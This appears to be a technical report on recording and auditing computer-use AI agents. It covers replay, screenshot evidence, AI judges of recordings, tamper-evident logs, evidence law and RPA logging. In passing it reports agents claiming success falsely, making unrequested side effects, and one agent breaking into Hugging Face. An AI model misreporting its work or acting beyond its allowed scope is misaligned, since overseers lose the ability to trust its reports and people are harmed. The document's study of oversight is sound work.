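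The clinic's own scripts run during playback, which matters if the patient and the clinic disagree about what the page showed. The operator can play the page back on a machine with no network connection. *Client-side Reconstruction of Composite Mementos Using ServiceWorker* (Alam, Kelly and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool that intercepts a replayed page's requests to keep live content out. Neither measure stops a stored script from displaying something different after a certain date. *Attacking (Users Of) The Wayback Machine* (DSHR's Blog, 2017) therefore advises using the stored source, rather than an image of the replayed page, for legal evidence and other critical purposes.

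### Working copies of websites

Researchers who test agents increasingly use copies of websites that have their own servers and databases. *WebHarbor* contains 153 such copies and 3,518 tasks, of which about a third require a login and about a third change stored data. A reset returns each site to a fixed starting state. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) builds on this collection and restores the database from a read-only original before every run. An agent that chooses 11:00 on such a site gets a confirmation for 11:00, which recorded responses can't provide.

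Making the copies accurate takes work. In a pilot with 26 sites built by coding agents, WebHarbor found visual defects in 13 and broken or shallow interactions in 14. People then reviewed each site in two or three rounds of one to two hours. *WebAnything* (2026) aims to build copies from real web addresses without manual work on each site.

These copies are better suited to testing an agent than to investigating an old session. *WebForge* notes that controlled sites usually lack pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays, which makes agents look more reliable than they are. If a slow reply caused the double booking, a fast copy of the clinic's site might never reproduce it. The clinic itself could do better by running the old version of its software with a database backup from just before the session.

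### Running the model again

The model may choose a different action even if the page is identical. It calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If a setting called temperature is 0, it always picks the most likely one, but small rounding differences on the provider's servers can still change the output. The provider may also have updated the model since the session.

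*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) tested agents on simulated sites where the same action in the same state always had the same result. The open models ran at temperature 0. Runs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents weren't guaranteed to be identical, but the results varied little. On the frozen pages used by Srivastava and colleagues, GPT-5 completed 51.3% of the test tasks, plus or minus 3.2 points. Results on single tasks can change more than the average does, because new failures and new successes cancel out.

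Small differences also add up over a session. If the model repeats its earlier choice with probability 0.98 at each step, the probability that it repeats all 50 steps is

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

The number of runs an investigator needs depends on the claim. A single run can establish that the agent is able to book the wrong clinic. To have a 95% chance of seeing a mistake at least once, if it occurs in a share $p$ of runs, the investigator needs

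$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

runs, rounded up. The table applies this formula and the usual ones for estimating and comparing rates.

| Aim | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| See a mistake that occurs in 10% of runs | 29 |
| See a mistake that occurs in 1% of runs | 299 |
| Estimate a rate near 50% to within 10 points | About 96 |
| Distinguish a 50% rate from a 40% rate, with an 80% chance of success | About 390 for each version |

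Twenty runs without a mistake are weak evidence that a fix has worked, because an agent that still failed in almost 14% of runs would have a 5% chance of completing all twenty.

These numbers assume the runs are independent. At temperature 0, twenty identical answers to the same input amount to little more than one observation. To support a claim about how the agent behaves in general, the investigator should also vary details such as the order of the appointments or the wording of the request.

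### Repeating actions on a live site

Replaying an old session on the live site can book a second appointment, repeat a purchase or resend a message. The agent might also notice the existing appointment and cancel it. A test account helps, but an appointment booked through it still takes a slot from a real patient unless the clinic handles test bookings separately.

The driver can block form submissions, but some sites also change data when a browser opens a link, such as a "cancel my appointment" link in an email. It is safer to allow only the requests the test needs and to stop before clicking "Confirm". Playing a DOM recording can also send requests to live sites, because the player may fetch images from them.

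Some playback programs can send a request to the live site when they find no recorded response. Operators should turn this off and let the run fail. Claude's incomplete applications reached the real visa website after practice versions failed to load, and a missing file could similarly cause a test of the clinic booking to make a real booking.

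## What screenshots and recordings can prove

Rerunning an agent can show what it tends to do, but resolving a dispute over one booking usually depends on images captured at the time. An authentic screenshot, meaning an unaltered file from the disputed session, proves that a particular display or viewport contained certain pixels at one moment.

A screenshot doesn't prove that the words in it were true. Anyone can use a browser's developer tools to change "11:00" to "9:00" on a clinic's page and then take an authentic screenshot of the result. A viewport screenshot also leaves out the address bar, so the page could belong to a practice copy of the site. The time in the corner of a desktop screenshot comes from that machine's clock, which may be wrong.

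### Four inferences that can fail

Suppose the record of the booking consists of a picture of the form, a click on "Confirm", and a picture of a page that reads "Appointment booked". Even if both pictures are authentic, the record does not prove any of the four things most people would conclude from it: that the agent's click made the booking, that the clinic accepted it, that the agent saw the confirmation, and that the agent did nothing else.

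Screenshots that show an appointment appearing just after an agent's click don't prove that the agent booked it. A receptionist might have taken the booking by phone while the agent was working. If the clinic's page refreshes itself, the appointment could then appear half a second after the agent clicked a button that did nothing. A network request from the button's click handler would be evidence that the agent made the booking, and the clinic's audit log would show whether a staff account did.

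A confirmation page can also be correct when it appears and wrong later. Many shops display "Thank you for your order" when they receive an order but collect the payment afterwards. If the bank then declines the card, the shop cancels the order, but the screenshot still shows the confirmation page. Some websites display a success message before the server has replied, to make the page feel faster. The order's status the next day is much better evidence of what the shop did.

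The agent may not have seen what a saved screenshot or recording shows. For example, a notice about a missed-appointment fee can be legible in the full-size recording but not in the smaller copy that the driver sent to the model. The model may also never have received the image, as in the EnvOS runs where models did not open screenshots.

To conclude that nothing else happened, a reader needs evidence from every place where something could have happened. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task on an emulated phone in which the agent had to record one video. It recorded three and reported success. A model judging from the final screenshot accepted the run, and so did an automatically written checking program. The paper's own system, also called VeriCUA, found the extra clips by reading the phone's media storage.

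Judges also miss side effects that are in the recording. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) describes a 195-step recording that Claude Opus 4.7 judged a success, even though the agent had published a list of software changes that the instruction hadn't requested.

### How accurately people and models judge recordings

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,302 runs on 351 web tasks by agents built on four models. Six experts looked at the screenshots, actions and stated reasoning, and recorded whether the agent in each run had succeeded, caused side effects or got stuck repeating actions. They could also open the website or the accessibility tree if the screenshots weren't enough. A second expert labelled some of the runs and agreed with the first about success 89.3% of the time.

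None of the 12 AI judges in the study reached 70% precision, so experts considered more than 30% of the runs that each judge passed to be failures. Rules written for each task had 83.8% precision but recognised only 55.9% of the successful runs, partly because they rejected correct answers that were worded differently. Side effects were much harder to judge. When a judge based on GPT-4o mini flagged one, it was right only about 7% of the time.

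Some of the judges' mistakes came from believing the agent. One agent stated that it had applied a search filter after several failed attempts, and the judge repeated the claim. Another judge missed a detail of the instruction. The user had asked the agent to buy cereal, and the judge wrote that the agent had bought it, although the agent had left it in the shopping cart.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, ran six agents on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. At least two people labelled each run from the task, the actions and the screenshots, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers' automatic judge, WebJudge, lists the task's requirements, picks out the relevant screenshots and gives a verdict. It ignores the agent's final answer, which Xue and colleagues found prone to false statements. WebJudge agreed with the human labels about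 85% of the time.

That figure doesn't hold for every agent. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested WebJudge on 106 runs by a different agent on Online-Mind2Web tasks, with new annotators. WebJudge's verdicts matched the annotators' on 64% of the runs, and it passed 40% of the runs they had marked as failures. Their own judge, the Universal Verifier, scores every screenshot against every requirement, so it is less likely to miss a decisive image in the middle of a run. Its verdicts matched the annotators' on 88% of the runs, and it passed 8% of the failures.

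Most of these runs had failed, so two judges who usually answered "failure" would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The published figures imply a $p_e$ of about 0.714, so the verifier's kappa is (0.88 − 0.714) / (1 − 0.714) ≈ 0.58. The annotators' kappa with each other was 0.53 to 0.57. The verifier therefore agreed with people about as much as they agreed with each other, and both levels of agreement were only moderate.

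After giving their own judgements, the annotators saw the verifier's verdict and reasoning. They then changed 16.6% of their judgements about the outcome, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues attribute this to failures the annotators had missed, although some annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation.

A verifier that rarely accepts failed runs can still reject many successful ones. The Universal Verifier rejected 31% of the runs that people considered successful. If an operator used it to check 1,000 bookings, of which 950 had succeeded, then at these rates it would catch 46 of the 50 failures but also reject about 295 good bookings. Only about one in seven of its rejections would be correct.

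Long recordings are harder to judge. The median item in *AgentHorizon* has 121 steps. People recorded pairs of similar desktop tasks, and the researchers swapped the instructions to create failures that look competent. In one, the instruction is to make a logo with a triangle, but the person draws a pentagon, then colours and exports it correctly. Sun and colleagues tested judges on OSReward, a set of 1,019 runs with human labels, and on tasks in an Android phone emulator. In the emulator, VeriCUA could also read files and databases. The table gives some of the best results from October 2026.

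| Judge | Test | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with tools | 528 hard items in AgentHorizon | Screenshots and actions | Accepted 71.8% of successes, rejected 90.0% of failures |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | All 1,019 runs in OSReward | The end of each recording | 89.7% correct |
| VeriCUA with Gemini 3.1 Pro | The 284 hard runs in OSReward | The recording | 73.1% correct |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Phone tasks | The final screenshot | 78.4% correct |
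| VeriCUA with Gemini 3 Flash | The same phone tasks | The screen, files and databases | 90.5% correct |

Newer models weren't in these comparisons and may do better. But a better model can't recover something that the recording doesn't contain.

### What structured evidence adds to images

VeriCUA separates "attested" evidence, such as a file or a screenshot taken after an action, from "asserted" evidence, such as the agent's closing message. Asserted evidence can suggest where to look, but it can't establish that the agent met a requirement. VeriCUA may also return a result of insufficient evidence. On the phone tasks, it decided 45% of cases when it could inspect only the interface, and 82% when it could also read stored data. The share of its decisions that were correct also rose, from 87.9% to 95.1%.

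On recorded WebArena runs, adding accessibility trees to the screenshots raised the share of cases VeriCUA could decide from 33% to 75%, but overall accuracy stayed at 80.0%. In undecided cases, VeriCUA fell back on a model's first impression, which was evidently right about as often as the verdicts based on evidence. The trees still help an auditor because more of the verdicts rest on specific evidence that someone else can check.

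Finding the cause of a failure is harder than recognising the failure. In *CUADebug*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had people find the earliest mistake in 204 failed desktop runs. Two annotators chose the same step 85.8% of the time before discussing their answers. According to the protocol, they were verifying diagnoses the software had proposed, which may have raised their agreement.

The CUADebug software lets a model choose which steps to inspect. For each step, it shows the model the screenshots from before and after the action, the action itself, the agent's reasoning and any error. On the 144 runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a Gemini model with this tool identified both the exact step and the exact type of mistake 19.4% of the time, compared with 11.1% when it received the text log and the last few screenshots in a single prompt. The researchers caution that the two setups differed in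 several ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the paired screenshots caused the gain. Results were mixed on two smaller sets of 30 runs.

Imperfect diagnoses were still useful. When Claude retried its failed tasks from just before the mistake, it completed 29.9% of them with CUADebug's diagnosis and 13.9% with only the earlier history. An investigator can use such a tool to find steps worth examining, but a tool that is wrong in four cases out of five is far too unreliable for assigning blame.

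*NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that keeps the agent's workspace running until an evaluator has inspected it. In its example, an agent exports a spreadsheet as a PDF. The log shows that the agent attempted the export, a file check shows that a PDF exists, and opening the PDF shows whether it contains the right data. A screenshot of the "Export" dialog would be evidence only of the attempt.

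The evaluator can also click and run commands, so it might change the workspace it is inspecting. NorthCUA therefore saves evidence of the final state before the inspection and logs the evaluator's operations separately. Otherwise, an investigator who opened and resaved the PDF could later attribute the new modification time to the agent.

Checks of files and databases can be wrong too. *SCALECUA* (2026) found that automatically generated checking programs agreed with experts on 82.5% of 160 runs. A program may look in the wrong folder or reject a valid result because its file name is unexpected.

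### Protecting the record from changes

In a dispute, the other side will also want to know whether anyone has altered the evidence. The driver can hash each screenshot at capture, before any other program handles the file, so that later changes can be detected. But if the driver stores the hashes beside the images, whoever replaces an image can replace its hash too.

Chaining the entries links each one to everything before it. If $r_i$ is entry $i$ and $H$ is the hash function, the driver stores

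$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

where the bars mean that the driver joins the previous hash and the new entry. Changing entry 40 of 200 changes its own hash and all 160 after it. A forger who can write to the file can recompute them in a fraction of a second, so the chain helps only if someone else already holds one of the later hashes.

Digital signatures make this forgery harder because they require a private key. The key has to be out of the agent's reach, but a desktop agent can open files and run programs on its own machine. The recorder should therefore run on another machine, or at least under a separate account, and send entries to storage that accepts new ones but blocks changes and deletions. The agent should have no write access to this storage. An administrator might have it, so the operator also needs a custody log of who has opened, copied or exported the files.

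*Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source package that creates such a chain. It runs inside an agent's program and writes one line for each tool call, model call, data access or approval. Anyone can verify the chain without a key or an account. But if an operator deletes a day's entries and rebuilds the chain, the file will still pass verification. Brian Kuan, who wrote the package, proposes an outside witness that periodically stores the number of entries and the latest hash. Kuan hopes to fund the project by selling this service, but the reasoning is sound whether or not Kuan provides it, because other people would have no reason to trust a witness the operator controls.

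Even an independent witness can't detect an action that never reached the log. In July 2026, an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, performing about 17,600 actions over five days. According to Kuan, Hugging Face could retrieve only some of the agent's logs. Hashing the surviving logs would protect them from later changes but wouldn't bring back the missing ones.

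Some gaps are easier to find if the operator plans for them. Nian and colleagues note that it may be impossible to tell from a record whether a phase never happened or just wasn't recorded, so they suggest explicitly marking the start and end of each phase. Operators can also check the record against a count from an independent source. If the model provider's bill lists 61 requests for a session and the archive contains 60, the archive is missing one.

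A complete and unaltered record can still be false. If the hit test returned "Confirm" when the click landed on "Back", the driver will hash, chain and sign the wrong name. It will do the same with a time from a wrong clock, and hashing a video doesn't reveal cuts made beforehand.

### Machine records in court

US federal courts treat authenticity and truth as separate questions. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering a record must produce enough evidence to support a finding that the record is what the party claims. One way to do this, under Rule 901(b)(9), is to describe the process or system that produced the record and show that it gives accurate results. For the clinic booking, the driver's developer could explain how the driver captures screenshots and assigns times to them.

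Since December 2017, two rules have allowed a written certification from a qualified person to replace this testimony. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process or system, such as the driver's log. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file, if a process of digital identification confirms the copy, usually by showing that it has the same hash as the original. The other side must receive notice and can challenge the certification. It can also accept that the log is authentic but argue that it is wrong.

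Repeal of Rule 901(b)(9) is under discussion. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* describes an October 2025 memo to the committee that drafts the Federal Rules of Evidence. The memo considered the criticism that the rule confuses authenticity with reliability, but warned that repealing it could disrupt the authentication of simple machine-generated evidence.

A party that presents a machine's conclusion through an expert has to satisfy Rule 702, the reliability test for expert testimony. Proposed Rule 707 would stop parties from avoiding this test by offering the output without an expert, according to LexBlog's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026). The output would have to help the court, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect their application to the case.

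Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) notes that the drafting committee reviewed proposed Rule 707 on 7 May 2026. The committee decided not to advance the rule, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that any version is now more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is needed at all and on a draft Rule 901(c), which covers evidence that may have been fabricated with AI. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

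Rule 707 would apply only to AI output that amounts to an expert opinion. A list of clicks probably wouldn't qualify, but an AI judge's conclusion that "the agent completed the booking correctly" might. A court applying the rule would have good reason to ask how often the AI judge is wrong on similar recordings.

Under the European Union's eIDAS Regulation of 2014, courts presume that a "qualified" electronic time stamp, issued by a supervised provider, shows the correct date and time and that the data attached to it is intact. The other side can try to prove otherwise. An operator could have such a provider stamp the latest hash in the agent's log every minute, which would make later changes hard to hide. But if someone falsified an entry at 10:16 and the provider stamped the log at 10:17, the presumption would apply to the false entry.

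## Two precedents: administrator session recording and software-robot logs

Companies kept records of work done on screens long before AI agents existed. They record the sessions of administrators, whose accounts can change or delete almost anything, and they log the work of software robots, which are scripted programs that click and type through ordinary interfaces. An agent chooses its own steps, as an administrator does, and can work unattended on thousands of cases, as a robot does.

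### A gateway that holds the password

An administrator who can delete a database can often delete the machine's logs too. Privileged access session recording keeps the evidence out of their reach by making them connect through a gateway:

1. The administrator signs in to the gateway under their own name and requests access to a server.
2. The gateway takes the password of the powerful account from a vault and uses it to open the connection.
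3. The gateway passes the screen to the administrator and the administrator's input to the server, and it records the session.
4. A supervisor can watch the session live and end it.

HashiCorp's *Boundary 1.0 releases RDP session recording and improved management* describes a gateway that injects the password into a remote desktop connection. Users never handle the password, so they are less likely to share or leak it.

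Products differ in what they record. Bravura Security captures screen video, keystrokes, the clipboard, process names and window titles, and streams them to its own server. It can record the user's whole desktop or only the window opened for the session. A recording of only that window would miss a second program on the same desktop. BeyondTrust also marks who controls the mouse and keyboard at each moment. An agent's recording needs the same marker if a person can take over partway through a task.

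According to Delinea's *Session Recording Overview*, a reader can search a recording for certain keystrokes or processes and go to that point in the video, instead of watching hours of it to find one command. This works well for administrators who type commands but badly for an agent that mostly clicks, because the keystrokes don't show what it clicked. A search for "Confirm" would miss a click on a "Confirm" button unless the driver had added the names of clicked elements to the index.

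During a security incident, an operator may need to stop sessions quickly. Ping Identity's *BeyondTrust Privileged Remote Access Connector* describes software that ends them by machine name or username.

### What the standards require

AU-14, a control in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) security catalogue SP 800-53, covers session recording. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)* reproduces its text. An organisation must be able to record, view, hear or log the content of a user's session in circumstances the organisation defines. It must also consult its lawyers, because monitoring employees raises legal questions. Optional additions to the control cover starting the recording when the system starts and letting authorised people watch remotely in real time. The guidance in myctrl.tools' *AU-14 Session Audit* mentions keystrokes, websites visited and file transfers,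 and describes session auditing as a supplement to ordinary event logging.

FedRAMP, the US programme that assesses cloud services for federal agencies, lists a baseline of controls for each class of service. None of these baselines includes AU-14, but all include basic rules on the content and protection of logs. The strictest class also requires "irrefutable evidence that an individual (or process acting on behalf of an individual)" performed actions such as approving or sending data. An agent is such a process, and most of the agent logs described so far would fall well short of that standard.

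Businesses that handle payment cards follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024). Requirement 10 covers logging, and several of its rules also suit agents.

| Rule | What it requires | For an agent that handles card data |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2.1.2 | Log every action by anyone with administrative access, including interactive use of system accounts | Log clicks as well as commands |
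| 10.2.1.3 | Log all access to the logs | Record who watched each session |
| 10.2.1.6 | Log when logging starts, stops or pauses | Mark gaps in a video |
| 10.3.1 | Let people read logs only if their job requires it | Control access to recordings separately from access to the agent |
| 10.3.3 | Promptly copy logs to a central server or another medium that is hard to modify | Move the record off the agent's machine |
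| 10.4.1.1 | Use automated tools to review logs | Flag unusual actions for a person to check |
| 10.5.1 | Keep logs for 12 months, with the last three immediately available | A seven-day default, as in Copilot Studio, is too short if this is the only log |

Requirement 10 covers employees, contractors, consultants and vendors but doesn't list AI agents, so there is some doubt about whether "any individual" in rule 10.2.1.2 includes an agent that works as an administrator. The rule also mentions system accounts, so it probably applies if the agent signs in with one. Schellman, a firm that assesses compliance, recommends capturing all interactive use of such accounts, authorised or not.

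PCI DSS requires logs to record, for each event, the user, the type of event, the time, whether it succeeded, where it came from, and the data or system affected. It doesn't specify video. The line "agent-07, click, 10:15:22, success, workstation 4, billing system" arguably contains all six details but doesn't show which button the agent clicked, so a company could have a compliant log and still be unable to explain what its agent did.

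### Published storage figures

Vendors' estimates of recording size differ a lot. Broadcom suggests allowing 1 MB per minute for web portals, 0.5 MB for remote desktops and 0.005 MB for text terminals. Akeyless suggests 150 MB to 1.5 GB per hour for remote desktops, which is 5 to 50 times Broadcom's figure. The difference may come from the video settings or from what customers do on screen. Broadcom's *Why session recording increases so large* describes a customer with files of up to 23 GB because a user had left the task manager open with its graph constantly moving. An animated advertisement in an agent's browser could have the same effect.

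PrivX estimates about 1.2 TB of recordings a year, assuming five administrative sessions per hour over an eight-hour working day. These sessions produce 600 MB per hour. An agent that worked at the same rate day and night would produce 600 MB × 24 × 365, or about 5.3 TB.

### How vendors have extended recording to agents

In 2025 and 2026, several companies that sell access control for administrators added products for AI agents. CyberArk announced its own in November 2025, with "agent activity auditing" among the features. Palo Alto Networks' *Secure AI Agents* (2026) explains that such an audit should contain the action, the agent that performed it, the human user it was acting for, and the resources affected. The log should include actions that the user didn't understand or know about.

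BeyondTrust records the sessions of AI agents as well as those of human users and service accounts, according to its *Get started with session management*. Ping Identity's *Agent Privilege* describes a gateway for MCP, a standard for connecting models to tools. The gateway grants access only when needed, injects the credentials and makes the session visible to the operator. Microsoft can copy logs of computer-use runs from Copilot Studio to Purview, its compliance service.

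Teleport records more of the agent's side of the session. Teleport's *Contain, audit, and control every agent* describes a proxy that captures prompts, the model's responses and stated reasoning, tool calls, and commands. Other software then summarises the session and assigns it a risk level, and a risky session can trigger a lock on the agent. Teleport's claim that this captures what agents "were thinking" overstates what a model's stated reasoning shows. The captured prompts are more valuable evidence.

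These are all vendors' descriptions of their own products, and "session visibility", for example, could mean anything from a list of requests to full video. Much of the new work also concerns agents that call tools. HashiCorp is building credential injection and logging for web requests because it believes agents mainly reach infrastructure through them. A computer-use agent may need the older product more. If its driver connects to a desktop through the gateway, the gateway can record the screen much as it would for a person.

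Such a recording would still lack the model's input, which the driver sends over a different connection. An operator needs one recording from the gateway and another from a proxy in front of the model, linked by a shared identifier.

### What carries over to agents

The most useful idea to borrow is that the recorder should be outside the control of whoever it records. For a desktop agent, that means running the recorder on a different machine. A recorder at the gateway does this, but it captures only what passes through the gateway. If the agent can reach the same system another way, such as through a saved login in another browser, the recording can look complete but omit much of the work.

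Having the gateway store the password and sign in has an extra benefit for agents, because it keeps the password out of more records. A password typed by a person is usually recorded only in the keystroke log, but one typed by an agent is also in the model's input or output and in the archived request, and it may be visible in a screenshot.

Each agent should also have its own account. The clinic's log can then show that a booking was made by an agent rather than the patient. Separate accounts also let an operator stop one agent at a time. If fifty agents share a username, ending sessions by username will interrupt all fifty, some of them halfway through a payment.

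Limits on who can view recordings should apply to recordings of agents too. A recording contains whatever was on screen, so someone who can watch it can read data that they may have no right to open in the original application. The limits should cover agents as well as people, because an agent with access to old recordings could find customer details that the operator had withheld from it.

### What doesn't carry over

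An investigator can ask an administrator why they deleted a file. The answer may be a lie, but the administrator may remember something that isn't in the recording. A model questioned a week later has only the text it is given, so it can't add anything from memory. The person who assigned the task can explain the instructions and any approvals, but usually not why the agent clicked one supplier rather than another.

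Live supervision depends on the supervised user working at human speed. Suppose a supervisor takes ten seconds to notice a problem and end the session. An administrator might enter one more command in that time, while a script that clicks four times a second would click 40 times. Ending the session doesn't undo anything the agent has already submitted. Requiring approval before an agent takes a consequential action is safer than relying on someone to watch.

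The number of sessions is the other problem. If an operator's agents run 10,000 half-hour sessions a month, they produce 5,000 hours of video. Watching it all at normal speed would take about 33 people working 150 hours a month each. AWS notes that manual review is difficult to sustain even for recordings of people, so companies don't fully analyse everything they record.

Teleport (2025) reports that customers using its AI-written summaries cut their review time by 90%. At that rate, the 5,000 hours would shrink to 500, which is work for three or four people. But a summary can repeat a mistake in the log or omit the decisive moment, and AI judges of agent recordings make both kinds of error. Reviewers should therefore also watch a random sample of the sessions the software rated harmless. Otherwise, they can't estimate how many bad sessions it misses.

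### Logs of software robots

Software robots have produced large numbers of sessions for years, and companies usually keep much less about each one. In robotic process automation, a developer builds a script that operates existing software through a fixed sequence of steps with some decisions in it, often using the same screens an employee uses. A robot, or bot, runs the script on one work item after another, such as the invoices in a queue.

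UiPath's *Log fields* lists what the company's robots record.

| Field | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|
| `robotName`, `machineName` | Which bot ran, and on which machine |
| `windowsIdentity` | Which user account it ran under |
| `processName`, `processVersion` | Which script, and which version of it |
| `jobId` | Which run |
| `queueName`, `transactionID` | Which work item |
| `activityInfo` | The step's name, state and arguments |
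| `processingExceptionReason` | Why a work item failed |

Developers can add fields to the log, but can't use them to override the job, script, version or robot name. The version is missing if a robot runs without a connection to Orchestrator, UiPath's management server. It makes sense to protect the identity fields in agent logs too, by having the driver write them and giving the model no way to change them.

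How much detail UiPath logs depends on a setting. At the Information level, it logs the start and end of each job and work item. At the Verbose level, it logs the start and end of every step, with the values of variables and arguments. The robot itself marks each work item as a success or a failure. A "success" is therefore a bit like an agent's closing message. It means that the script reached the step that reports success, which can happen even if, for example, the invoice it processed is wrong.

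UiPath records images mainly for failed jobs. When an unattended job fails, UiPath can supply screenshots of the moments before. By default it takes one every half second for 40 seconds, or about 80 images, and keeps them for 30 days. Developers can also turn on video of the last three minutes. UiPath suggests recording every job for only a limited period, to look for odd behaviour, and then keeping only the recordings of failed jobs. If a job pauses, perhaps to wait for an approval, and later resumes, the video covers only the part after the pause, so a video of an agent could omit everything the person had been asked to approve.

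Blue Prism, another large vendor, recommends logging very little once a bot is in regular use. According to its *Logging Best Practice*, a usable audit trail often needs only decisions, choices between several branches, errors, and the step that fetches the next work item. In production, developers should turn off the logging of parameters (the values that go into and out of each step). The log may include case numbers but should not include clients' personal information.

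Blue Prism's logging advice is partly about database size. A bot that runs all day can produce a log too large to archive, so the company advises stopping each bot at least once every 24 hours. It also describes a common practice of logging everything in the first week, half as much in the second, and less as the process becomes stable. An operator could reduce an agent's screenshots in the same way, but with less confidence. A month of good results from a fixed script is decent evidence that it handles those kinds of cases, whereas an agent may handle the next identical case differently.

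### Joining bot logs to business records

A bot log can show that a step failed without showing whether the failure mattered. *Bot Log Mining* (Egger, ter Hofstede and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to combine these logs with records of the wider business process. In its example, a monthly payroll calculation fails 80% of the time. The business records show the failures and the resulting delays, while the bot's log shows that the cause is a spreadsheet the bot can't open. An analyst needs both records to connect the delays with their cause.

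The method first converts the bot logs into a standard format with ten attributes, such as the step, time, bot, script version and success. UiPath's logs included nine of the ten by default, Blue Prism's included six, and Automation Anywhere's included only one. Developers had to add the rest, including the bot's identity and script version for Blue Prism and Automation Anywhere.

None of the three supplied the tenth attribute, which connects a bot's step to the business record. This attribute could be a document number that appears in both logs. The software matches the values and inserts the bot's steps at the right place in the business process. Without such a number, an analyst has to match events by other means, such as timing. An agent's log needs the same connection, which the operator can easily provide by recording the invoice or booking number in every step.

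Egger and colleagues then calculate two measures for each step $A$. The first is the share of its events that failed. The second compares how long the rest of the process took after a failure with how long it took after a success:

$$ETI_A = \bar{d}_{failed} - \bar{d}_{success}$$

If invoices take another 30 hours on average when "Open invoice" fails and 6 hours when it works, the measure is the difference, 24 hours. This doesn't prove that the failure caused the delay, because damaged or unusual invoices might fail more often and also take people longer to handle. The researchers tested the approach on one real and three artificial bot logs. These tests are better evidence that the logs can be joined than that the measures lead to good decisions.

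### Why a short log can explain a bot

Blue Prism's advice works because the reader also has the script. If $v$ is the script's version, $x$ the work item and $r_1, \ldots, r_{t-1}$ the application's responses so far, the bot's next action is

$$a_t = f_v(x, r_1, \ldots, r_{t-1})$$

The developer has already reduced those responses to a few questions, such as "Is this supplier on file?" A script without loops and with ten yes-or-no decisions has at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ paths, and ten logged answers are enough to identify the path it took. Someone reading the log can use the work-item number to find the original invoice and work out the values the script typed.

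An agent's next action comes from a probability distribution that depends on its instructions $i$ and everything it has observed:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_1, \ldots, o_t, i)$$

A computer-use agent might respond to a banner, a pop-up or a sentence in an email, and no developer has specified which decisions matter. The operator therefore can't list the decisions in advance and log only their outcomes. The model's version and instructions don't determine the agent's actions either. HashiCorp likewise notes that agents' commands can vary "even for the same identical objective".

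The operator therefore has to keep the observations. A log of an agent's actions can show the path it took, as a log of a bot's decisions can, but the agent has no script that explains why it took that path. The parameters that Blue Prism recommends leaving out are much of the evidence an investigator of an agent would need. Keeping them also makes privacy harder to protect, because an agent's record may have to include the page on which a customer's details appeared, whereas a bot's log can replace those details with a case number.

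A bot's script and logged decisions won't show that an unexpected pop-up covered a button or that a page loaded too slowly, so screenshots on failure are useful. Some scripts also call an AI model for one step, such as reading the total from a scanned invoice. The operator should keep the model's input and output for that step, even if the rest of the log stays short.

### How auditors test a bot

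The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of companies listed in the US to assess their controls over financial reporting, and many of these companies also need an outside auditor's opinion on the controls. If a software robot enters invoices, the auditor may test it as part of those controls.

The auditor usually starts with the controls around the bot. Someone other than the developer should have tested and approved the version in use, and few people should be able to change it. The bot's account should have only the rights it needs, so that it can't, for example, both create a supplier and approve a payment to that supplier. Someone should also deal with the items the bot rejects. The auditor can use the log to help test these controls, for example by picking an invoice from the accounts, finding the run by its work-item number, and checking that the version in the log is the approved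 one.

If those controls work, the auditor can often test just one example of each type of transaction, because the script should treat similar invoices the same way. Under certain conditions, US auditing rules also allow an auditor to rely on an earlier year's test of an automated control after verifying that the program hasn't changed.

One correct invoice is much weaker evidence about an agent than about a bot. By the formula used earlier for rerunning a session, an auditor would need 59 independent runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a mistake that occurs in 5% of invoices. The provider may also update the model between audits. A company can make the audit easier by adding an ordinary program that compares each entered amount with the purchase order and holds back any invoice that doesn't match. The auditor can test that program in the same way as a bot, whatever the agent does.

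### One invoice, recorded three ways

Suppose a company receives invoice 20417 from a paper supplier. The net amount is 1,500, the tax is 300 and the total is 1,800. A manager must approve any invoice above 1,600. The accounting system records a total of 1,500, so nobody asks the manager to approve it, and the supplier receives 300 too little.

First, suppose an employee with a powerful finance account entered the invoice through a recorded gateway. The session took six minutes, so the recording is about 3 MB at Broadcom's rate for remote desktops. The keystroke log contains "1500", and the video shows the full invoice open beside the form. The investigator can see the mistake but not the reason for it, so they ask the employee, who says they thought the company recorded tax separately.

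Now suppose a bot entered it. With only decisions and work items logged, the record might look like this in simplified form:

```
09:02:10  robot AP-03  EnterInvoice 3.2.1  item 20417  started
09:02:14  decision "Supplier on file?"      Yes
09:02:15  decision "Amount above 1,600?"    No
09:02:21  item 20417  finished              Success
```

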